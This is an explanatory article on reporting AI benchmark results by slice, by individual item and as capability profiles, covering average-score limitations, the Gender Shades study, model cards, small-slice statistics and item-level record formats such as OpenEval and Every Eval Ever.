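# Disaggregated, item-level and capability-profile reporting of AI evaluation results

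## What an average score leaves out

Developers, academics and government institutes test AI systems to learn what they can do and where they fail. Most of these tests produce a single number, such as the share of questions a model got right. Three kinds of reporting provide more detail. Disaggregated reporting gives separate results for parts of a test, item-level reporting gives the result on every question, and a capability profile describes a system by several capabilities instead of one score.

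### How a benchmark result is made

An item is a single question or task on a test (many papers call it an instance). A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns credit on an item when its final answer exactly matches the stored one.

To evaluate a model, a researcher runs it on a set of items and scores each response. The score is often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, but it can be partial credit, the time the model took, or the reward it collected in a game. The researcher then averages the scores into one number, the aggregate score. Some leaderboards average again across many tasks or benchmarks. A researcher can also average over a slice, a subset of items that share a feature such as topic, language or difficulty.

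*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes GSM8K's word problems as a stand-in for multi-step mathematical reasoning, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. Psychologists call such a target a construct, meaning an ability or trait that a test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

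BBQ is a benchmark meant to measure social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that merely reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models rank on dozens of benchmarks. The ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Bias benchmarks agree rather poorly with each other, so some of that difference may arise because "bias" is a vague label. Still, when a company reports high BBQ accuracy as evidence of low bias, the score may largely reflect how well its model reasons.

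### Two models with the same score

Averaging a benchmark's results loses information, even when the benchmark is valid. Suppose two models take a benchmark with 60 routine items and 40 hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 routine items | 54 right (90%) | 42 right (70%) |
| 40 hard items | 16 right (40%) | 28 right (70%) |
| All 100 items | 70 right (70%) | 70 right (70%) |

The models are tied on a leaderboard, but a company's cases may have a different mix of easy and hard. If 80% of them are hard and each model keeps its success rate on each kind of case, model A should succeed on 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of them, and model B on 70%. If only 10% are hard, model A is the better choice, because it should succeed on 85% and model B still on 70%. The models tie only when 40% of cases are hard, which is the share the benchmark's makers chose.

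*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the talent-network company Toptal, tested seven models on 100 programming tasks written by practising engineers, running each model five times per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the two models' scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42. On 14 tasks their scores differed by 40 points or more, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six. Gaps that wide are unlikely to be noise, since repeated runs on one task typically varied by about 14 points for Claude and 7 for GPT.

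The two also differ in how reliably they succeed. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs of 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude. Claude earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT. A user who can generate several attempts and check them would have reason to prefer Claude, and a user who gets only one attempt might well prefer GPT.

Statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found the same ambiguity in older tests. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, a set of models averages roughly 83% on each of two tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models' results vary less between attempts at the same question, and more between questions, than on the logic task. At one extreme, a model could score 83% by always solving 83% of the questions and never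 the rest; at the other, it could have an 83% chance of solving each question, and only then would retrying help.

### The argument against reporting only the average

The best-known statement of the problem is *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article that Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2023. They were worried about systems being introduced into cars and hospitals, where a failure can be devastating, and they made three complaints about aggregate scores.

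Averages conceal where a system fails. One face classifier was 90% accurate overall but wrong on 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Similarly, an AI system that screened for breast cancer better overall than six radiologists missed several cancers that all six caught. The overall score makes the system look like a replacement for the radiologists, but the breakdown of its errors makes a much better case for using both.

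Burnell and colleagues also object that a simple average gives every task equal weight, usually without anyone defending the choice. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, includes one on understanding sports and others on causal reasoning, and each counts the same towards the overall score. No average is neutral, because every average needs some set of weights. Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to explain the weights they choose.

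Finally, an aggregate score depends on the mix of items as well as on the system. If researchers retested the face classifier on light-skinned faces alone, its accuracy would rise sharply even though the classifier had not changed. For the coding results, Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate that rerunning the models on the same 100 tasks would move a model's score by 0.4 to 1.9 points either way, while using a different but equally reasonable set of tasks would move it by 3.3 to 5.5. Four of their seven models score within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, another benchmark of original coding tasks, but span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The two benchmarks also differ in their scoring and in the software that connects the model to its tools, so the choice of tasks cannot explain all of that difference.

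A model can have a higher average score without a broad advantage across tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the higher average also won on more than 60% of the component tasks, whether its lead was more than trivial relative to the variation between tasks, and whether the lead would survive the removal of up to a fifth of the tasks. On average across the leaderboards, more than half of the pairs failed at least one check. The rate was lower for language models, at 39% on a version of the 57-subject exam MMLU and 44% on LiveBench. The removal check is strict because it assumes the worst possible choice of tasks to drop, so near-ties almost always fail it. The count of wins is a much less demanding check, but the model with the higher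 average still did not win more than 60% of the tasks in 34% of pairs on MMLU and 39% on LiveBench.

Averages are still useful. They allow quick comparisons and are less noisy than results on small slices. When real cases resemble the benchmark's mix, they also give a fair estimate of how often a system will succeed. Oh accepts that picking the model with the highest average is reasonable for many applications.

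### The guidelines and their costs

Burnell and colleagues end with four guidelines for researchers and organisations:

1. Break results down by the features of the problem that affect performance, or that researchers have reason to think affect it. Explain any decision to aggregate, and describe the analyses behind the results.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features of the items systematically, and annotate each item with those features.
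3. Publish every recorded result for each system on each item, including response times, rewards and traces of the system's behaviour where they exist.
4. Publish information about the items too, with their labels and annotated features.

The guidelines depend on one another. Drawing up the table for models A and B requires first marking each item as routine or hard, and outsiders would need the results on each item to redo the table with a better definition of "hard".

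The same article acknowledges the difficulties of detailed reporting. Annotating items takes a lot of work, and deciding which features matter takes expertise and sometimes separate research. Detailed results need more space than a conference paper allows, although authors can put them in an online supplement. Privacy or practical constraints will sometimes prevent the release of results on individual items.

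Slices are smaller than the whole test, so their scores are noisier. In the worked example, model A's overall 70% has a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, but its 40% on the hard items has a margin of about 15. Checking many slices also raises the chance of a false positive. If two models are equally good on all of 20 independent slices, a researcher who compares them on each slice at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Burnell and colleagues recommend using large and varied sets of items, correcting for multiple comparisons, and naming the important features in advance where possible. They do not think one format suits every case, and would weigh the resources a detailed analysis requires against the harm a failure could do.

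Researchers have been slow to report results in more detail. The article cites a count showing that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results, and attributes this to a research culture built around leaderboards, tight page limits and fast publication. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author, conceded in a summary by the Santa Fe Institute that new publication rules would be only a start, because so much AI development happens in industry. Three years later, the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark run produces detailed results, which evaluators still routinely throw away once they have the average.

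### Performance on a test and ability

Another problem is that the 70% in the worked example describes only how one model did on 100 particular items, while people who quote such a figure usually want to make a larger claim. Better record-keeping alone would not fix this.

The most modest way to generalize from a benchmark score is to similar items. NIST uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider population of questions like them. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. How well a score generalizes also depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score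 on it is a poor guide to how well a model handles larger numbers. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% used only items from readily available datasets.

A claim about ability goes further still. An ability is supposed to be a property of the system, one that stays the same when somebody swaps an easy test for a difficult one. Accuracy does not stay the same. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that reading ability off a score is always an inference, and that it needs a theory of how ability produces right and wrong answers. Evaluators who simply take the average have adopted such a theory without stating it. It is close to classical test theory, developed for human examinees in the early 20th century, in which

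observed score = true score + random error.

For an average score to estimate the true score, the errors must average out to zero and be unrelated to the true score. Averaging also treats every item as equally informative about the examinee. Jo and Wilson think the assumption about errors is tolerable for people but wrong for current AI systems, whose answers shift systematically with a question's phrasing, the model's settings and the surrounding text. Adding items does not cancel an error that shifts the scores on all of them in the same direction.

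An average score also does little to help predict performance on an individual problem. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this figure gives no informed estimate of the model's chance of solving a particular AIME problem, even when the problem is known to be very easy or very difficult.

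### Slices, item-level records and ability profiles

Reporting by slice is the smallest change to current practice. The evaluator groups the items by a feature and gives an average for each group, as in the table for models A and B. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the report covers only the features that someone thought to label.

An item-level record keeps the item, the test conditions, the model's response and the score, so other people can group the results in ways the evaluator never considered. Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that was excellent at telling ships from horses and other categories, but relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the source of the picture. A report broken down by category would have shown high accuracy on horses without revealing this fault. Someone had to examine how the system handled individual images to find it.

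An ability profile is meant to describe the system itself, whereas slices and records describe its performance on a given set of items. Zhou and colleagues use a written rubric to rate how much of each ability an item demands, then define a model's level on that ability as the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Because the scale does not depend on which items a benchmark contains, such a profile could in principle apply to tasks that nobody has tested yet. However, it relies on more assumptions than a table of slices does, because its accuracy depends on the demand ratings and the assumed link between demands and success.

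## Breaking scores down by group, topic and skill

To break a score down, an evaluator picks features that might affect performance, labels every item with them, computes a score for each slice, adds a margin of error and then compares the results. The arithmetic is easy, but picking the right features, getting trustworthy labels and deciding what a gap means are much harder.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is still the standard example of a breakdown by group. It tested three products, offered in 2017 by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed from a photograph whether a face was male or female.

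The existing test sets had too few darker-skinned women for this. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled two of them by skin type and found that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one and 7.4% in the other. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin types. About 21% of the portraits show darker-skinned women.

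A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru merged the types into two groups, "lighter" and "darker", partly because anyone judging skin from a photo can easily be off by one type. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did. The table shows the share of faces each product got wrong.

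| | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting by one feature at a time would have been misleading. Nearly all of Face++'s errors were on women, mostly darker-skinned women, and it did about as well on darker men as on lighter men. A split by skin tone alone, with errors on 16.5% of darker faces and 4.7% of lighter ones, would have suggested a general problem with dark skin.

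Differences between the photographs could have explained the results, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in this set and made no other errors. Photo quality therefore can't fully explain the errors, but the test doesn't show that skin colour causes them. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may correlate with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data. Muthukumar later concluded that skin type itself has little effect on such classifications, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020).

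*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that *Gender Shades* led all three companies to address the gaps, even though the cause of the gaps was not settled. One of the three later stopped developing face-analysis systems, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

### Model cards and the choices behind a breakdown

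Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers routinely publish such breakdowns. A model card is a one- to two-page document that accompanies a model and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The factors can be groups of people, instruments (such as the type of camera) or environments (such as the lighting). The card should give results for each factor alone and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.

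One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a smile detector. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. A single accuracy figure per group would have combined these two kinds of error, which matter to different users. Missed smiles are acceptable, for example, in an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo album.

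The other card covers Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. Real comments that mention gay people are more often abusive than average, so a breakdown of real comments would not show whether the word or the abuse had raised the score. To avoid this problem, the evaluators inserted different identity terms into the same template sentences. The first version of the tool did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version performed much more evenly.

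A model card is only as accurate as the people who write it, and Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes "Fairness Cards" for models that generate text or images. These would require results by slice, which model cards only recommend. Developers would also have to report how often the model refuses requests, and how much the results change with the random seed and the settings that control its output. Refusals matter because a model can serve one group worse by declining more of its requests.

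Barocas and colleagues go through the decisions behind a breakdown, including who runs the evaluation and which data and metric it uses. Several of these decisions can create or hide a gap between groups. If an evaluator tests a face-identification system only on photos in which software has already detected a face, the results leave out everyone the detector missed. A gap can also look small or large depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the difference is 9 percentage points, but non-binary people are ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected.

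The hardest decision is what to do about other differences between the groups. In a 2019 evaluation, NIST found that face-recognition systems failed to match two photos of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. But the time between the two photos also differed between the groups, and that may explain the result. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to deal with such a factor:

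- Use data that mirrors real use. This is comparatively easy, but it leaves any coincidental link in place.
- Hold the factor constant, for example by testing only in good light. This can remove the very problem that the evaluator is looking for, because poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin.
- Test every group under a range of conditions. This gives the most conclusive answer, and it needs the most data and labels.

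Few evaluators have the resources for the last option, so Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known breakdowns as exploratory, which means they suggest hypotheses without settling them. A confirmatory evaluation has to state its hypotheses clearly and account for everything else that could affect performance.

### Slices that a model finds

Few benchmarks list the skills that each item requires. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label them. For each item, GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step solution and named the skill behind each step, from broad to narrow. For a question about sheet music, the names ranged from "perception" to "treble clef recognition". The researchers then grouped 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks by shared skill, which gave 278 slices with at least 100 items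 each.

To check GPT-4o's skill labels, the researchers had three other models judge a sample, with irrelevant skills mixed in to catch any model that approved everything. The models judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels relevant, and people judged 95.7% of a smaller sample relevant. The rate was about the same for questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. These checks do not show whether GPT-4o left out relevant skills.

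Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of each other. But Gemini was 18 points more accurate than the other two, on average, at computing molar mass, and 19 points less accurate at applying constitutional law. To test whether such differences carry over to new items, Moayeri and colleagues assigned each item to the model that did best on other items involving the same skills. This raised overall accuracy by up to 3.2 points compared with using one model for every item. The gain was 3.5 to 6.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam, even though most items outside that exam involved images.

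Most items need several skills, so a model that is bad at one of them will also score badly on the slices for the others. Moayeri and colleagues checked for this by turning single solution steps into short questions, such as which notes appear in a musical score, and asking each one five times. The models' answers contradicted each other more often on skills with lower slice scores (a correlation of −0.675). This supports the slice scores overall, but a model may still score badly on a particular slice because it lacks other skills those items need.

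Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arranged capabilities in a tree, so that an evaluator does not have to decide in advance how fine the slices should be. The method has four stages:

1. A language model describes the capability that each item tests, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together.
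3. A clustering algorithm splits the items into groups, then splits each group again, until every branch ends in a single item.
4. A language model names each group by summarizing the names of the groups below it.

To find weaknesses, the evaluator sets an accuracy threshold and works down the tree from the top. At each group, a statistical test checks whether the model's accuracy is significantly below the threshold. The method reports a group as a weakness only if all its sufficiently large subgroups also fail. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but fine at basic arithmetic, the report should name "abstract algebra" rather than "algebra".

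On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Zeng and colleagues also created synthetic test results with known weaknesses, and their method for finding weaknesses generally identified these better than two earlier methods. When they trained a small Llama model on extra problems generated to target its weaknesses, its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when they used general mathematics problems.

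A low score on a branch may still have a cause other than a weak model. The trigonometry problems may be harder than the counting problems, a difference that rubrics for rating an item's demands are meant to measure. The scoring can also be at fault. In the tree for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, two small and much weaker models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked far above GPT-4 on a branch labelled as inclusive and ethical communication. Zeng and colleagues read the items and found many toxic requests, on which voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

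### The noise in small slices

All of these methods divide a fixed number of items into smaller slices. If a model gets 60% of a 25-item slice right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) = 0.098, so the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 79%. With 100 items it runs from 50% to 70%, and with 400 items from 55% to 65%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Scores on two separate 25-item slices need to differ by about 27 points before the difference is significant.

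The formula also fails when a slice contains no errors. Microsoft's classifier made none on the South African portraits of lighter-skinned women, so the formula would give a margin of error of zero. But there were only about 27 such portraits, and a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would get all 27 right about 6% of the time.

Making many comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and automatic methods can easily produce hundreds of slices.

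Suppose two equally good models each get 60% of the items right and their errors are unrelated. On a slice of 100 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points. Among 278 independent slices, the largest difference would typically be about 20 points through luck alone, which is as big as the largest gaps Moayeri and colleagues report. This calculation overstates the role of luck in their results, because real models tend to fail on the same items, and the slices in their study overlap and often hold more than 100 items. The gain from assigning items to the best model is also good evidence that some differences are real. Even so, the largest gap out of hundreds is probably bigger than the true difference.

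The easiest remedy is to name the important slices before looking at the results. With three planned comparisons instead of 20, the chance of a false alarm falls from 64% to 14%. An evaluator who doesn't know what to look for can search half of the items and check any findings on the other half.

Another remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each comparison. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back below 5%. But two slices of 25 items would then have to differ by about 42 points instead of 27, so the evaluator will miss many real differences. Zeng and colleagues did not correct the tests in their tree, and instead leave users to choose a stricter threshold. They did confirm on separate items that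 accuracy on the reported weaknesses was generally below the threshold.

### Sharing information between slices

Groups shrink quickly when evaluators combine features such as age, gender and race. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) studied a system that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Their test sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of age, gender and race had fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", so nobody learns how well the system works for them.

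Instead of judging each small group only by its own few results, an evaluator can also use the results for everyone else. One standard method, known as empirical Bayes, pulls each slice's score towards the overall average:

estimate = average + w × (slice score − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here τ² measures how much the true scores vary between slices, and σ² is the sampling variance of this slice's score. Suppose the average is 75% and the true scores typically vary by 8 points around it. If a model scores 60% on a slice of 25 items, w is 0.4 and the estimate is 69%. If it scores 60% on 400 items, w is 0.91 and the estimate is 61%. The smaller slice's estimate is closer to the average because chance is likely to account for more of its low score.

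Herlihy and colleagues used a regression that can also use what the groups have in common. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 draws on the results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80, as well as on medical facts such as the number of earlier hospital stays. The regression also contains a separate term for each exact combination, in case the group's score differs from what its separate characteristics would suggest. A penalty keeps these terms near zero unless the data support them. With no penalty the method returns the raw scores, and with a very large one it gives every group the same score. The evaluator chooses a penalty in between by testing which one gives estimates that best predict held-out data.

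To test this, the researchers treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Estimates from both the regression and empirical Bayes were much closer to the true values than the raw scores were, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

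The drawback is that these methods bias estimates towards the average, so a system that treats a small group terribly will look better than it is. An evaluator looking for harm would do well to publish the raw score and the group's size next to the adjusted estimate.

Any method can mislead if the evaluator treats related samples as independent evidence. Herlihy and colleagues also reanalysed a test of speech-recognition software that used 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated every snippet as independent, the error rates seemed to depend on particular combinations of race and gender. When they averaged each speaker's snippets first, race and gender each still mattered, but the evidence for an extra effect of the combination disappeared.

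Government institutes now recommend similar models for general AI benchmarks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for generalized linear mixed models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind NIST's summary. These models estimate the difficulty of each item along with the performance of each AI model, and separate the sources of variation in the results. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a similar framework, HiBayES, for results with several levels, such as repeated attempts at items grouped into subdomains within domains. The institute argues that conventional analyses ignore this structure and so overestimate or underestimate what AI models can do.

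### What a gap between groups means

Even a gap measured without noise may not be a fault in the system. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible model will usually perform unequally when the groups differ. For example, a model might know every patient's exact risk of a disease. If each patient in group A has a risk of either 10% or 90%, the model's best guess will be right 90% of the time. If each patient in group B has a risk of either 40% or 60%, its best guess will be right only 60% of the time. The 30-point gap comes from the difference in the patients' risks, and no model could close it using the same information.

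Pfohl and colleagues examined six ways groups can differ. In some, the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk. In others, people who look identical in the data have different risks depending on their group. Even the best possible predictions did not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the six. If data collection is also biased, so that a person's chance of appearing in the data depends on both their group and their outcome, a model can look accurate for every group in the data and still be wrong about the real population. Nobody can detect this from the data without knowing how people were selected.

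Pfohl and colleagues also recommend computing the model's performance on the whole population, with more weight given to people who resemble the members of a group. If the result matches the model's actual performance on the group, the group's different characteristics explain the gap. They tested this on gaps between racial and ethnic groups in US census data. For a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in characteristics explained much of the gaps. They generally did not for a model that predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to that model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

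But this comparison can hide a model's poor performance on a group. Suppose a model predicts outcomes poorly for people with a certain combination of characteristics because the developer had little data on them, and most of these people belong to one group. The model will do equally badly on the few people from other groups who share those characteristics, so the reweighted comparison will show no gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit and want evaluators to use the method alongside the ordinary breakdown. Herlihy and colleagues add that an innocent explanation for a gap does not lessen the harm to the people affected. Such an explanation mainly helps a developer choose a remedy. For example, if a speech recognizer fails one group because of noisy recordings, better noise removal may help more than adding new voices to the training data.

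The objection is strongest for predictions about an uncertain future, such as illness or income, where even a perfect model must sometimes be wrong. It is weaker against *Gender Shades*. The products made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, the gap persisted among portraits of similar quality, and the companies responded by working on their products. This suggests that the high error rates for darker-skinned women came mostly from the software rather than from limits in the photographs.

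## Publishing the result on every test item

Every breakdown by group, topic or skill starts from a list of which items the system got right. Outsiders can check or redo the breakdown only if the evaluator publishes a record for every item, with enough detail for them to use it.

### What a record has to contain

Item numbers and scores are not enough without the text of the items and responses. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-ran three older language models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford project that publishes its results item by item, and compared their score on each item with the official one. Most scores matched, and the stored text helped to explain several mismatches. On a benchmark about matching product listings, the two runs had no items in common. The order of the underlying data had changed, so the same recipe picked different examples.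 On a reasoning benchmark, one model's official scores were zero because its responses were blank, which would have looked like a reasoning failure from the scores alone. The new run produced real answers that earned low scores.

A record must also include the exact prompt the model received. Evaluators run benchmarks with software called a harness, which often adds worked examples or changes the layout of the answer options. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another.

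The model's exact version matters too. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published results and flags missing information. The system lists two scores for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two organisations may well have tested different ones. The EvalEval Coalition, the research network behind both projects, also asks developers to disclose the settings of each run, including how the model selects words, the limits on its reasoning and answer length, and the number of attempts it gets.

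Even a familiar measure can hide a choice about scoring. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The formula is

perplexity = e^(total loss / N),

where the loss is a penalty for poor predictions and N is the length of the text. Batzner and colleagues show that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if N counts tokens (the word fragments that models read) and 8.79 if N counts words. The model and its predictions are identical in both cases.

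The record for an agent, a model that works through a task by using tools, should be longer and include every message, every tool call and what the tool returned, along with the tools available and any limits on messages or tokens. It should also name the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, because the choice of scaffold can greatly change the score. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the scaffold Claude Code and 42.2% with one called CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% compared with 42.2% with Claude Code.

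### Two records side by side

The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should release item-level data in a common format whenever they publish a score. The same team built OpenEval, a public collection organised by item, to show that this can be done. Every Eval Ever is also a common format and public collection, but it is organised by run, meaning one model's results from one evaluation.

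The table compares a sample record from the OpenEval website with one from the Every Eval Ever page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the collection.

| | OpenEval | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A conversation in which a user complains that the assistant didn't answer all the questions | "If 2^10 = 4^x, what is the value of x?" |
| Correct answer | None, because the task is open-ended | 5 |
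| Prompt as given | Identical to the item, with no added examples | Not listed separately |
| Model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 12,000 tokens, no tools | In a linked file about the whole run |
| Response | Full text, plus text from the model's reasoning | Two lines of algebra ending in x = 5 |
| Score | 0.78 | 1 |
| Basis for the score | GPT-4o judges the response using a checklist | The answer taken from the response, "5", matches the stored one |

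The OpenEval item comes from WildBench, a benchmark of tasks from real users. Its checklist includes questions about whether the response answers everything the user asked and whether the answers are correct. Because the record includes the judge's name and the checklist, a sceptic could have another model or a person mark the same response again.

OpenEval stores all the models' responses to an item under that item, and the scores under each response, so a reader can see in one place how 50 models handled one question. In Every Eval Ever, one file records who carried out the run, which model they tested, with what settings, and whether a high score is good or bad. A second file, with a line for each item, is optional, so the collection can include a score from a paper that contains no item-level results. Because sources often number the same items differently, each line can include a code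 computed from the question and its correct answer, so that lines about the same item can be matched.

Even a full record needs careful reading. The OpenEval sample gives the response's log-probability as 0.0, which would mean the model was certain to write exactly those words. The list of tokens beside it is empty, so the zero is almost certainly a placeholder for a missing value.

OpenEval holds 10.7 million responses from 444 models to 160,000 items. That is about 67 responses per item, so most models have not answered most items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Some of the data comes from existing collections such as HELM, and the team has added results on social topics, including cultural knowledge and emotional intelligence.

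Every Eval Ever is broader, with about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, but much of it is less detailed. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and papers usually report only aggregate scores. Coverage is best for text-based tests of a single model, and weaker for tests that involve images, human preferences or several agents working together. Coverage is also skewed heavily towards a few American companies.

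An aggregate score can leave basic facts about a test unclear, such as how many questions it used. A table on the Hugging Face page lists 11 models' accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of several hundred questions for AI assistants, but doesn't give the number of questions used. Every score is 0%, 3.8% or 11.5%, which match 0/26, 1/26 and 3/26, so the evaluators probably used only 26 questions. If so, the best models answered just two more questions correctly than the next group.

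### How much evaluators publish

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues cited a finding that 4% of papers fully reported their results. That figure comes from a 2018 study, so it describes AI research before the current generation of language models. More recent counts measure something slightly different, which is how often published scores come with the settings needed to repeat the test.

HELM already releases the prompts, responses and scores for individual items. The UK AI Security Institute created Inspect, free software that can log the full transcript for each item, so an evaluator who uses it may already have most of an item-level record. Batzner and colleagues also name the research organisations Epoch AI and METR among those that release the evaluations they run. But the formats differ, so anyone combining the results has to convert them first.

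Ghosh and colleagues checked about 102,000 published results for two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random the responses are, and the maximum response length. For agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For agents, the plan and the limits were always missing.

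Both the developer and an independent evaluator had reported a result for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the independent evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

These figures describe what the system collected, which may be less than what evaluators disclosed. For example, a paper might state its temperature in a footnote that never reached the database. A few large sources also dominate the totals. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of 31 reporting formats equal weight, 23% of results stated the temperature, compared with about 6% in the count by Ghosh and colleagues. Both numbers are low, but the 6% figure partly reflects which sources are largest.

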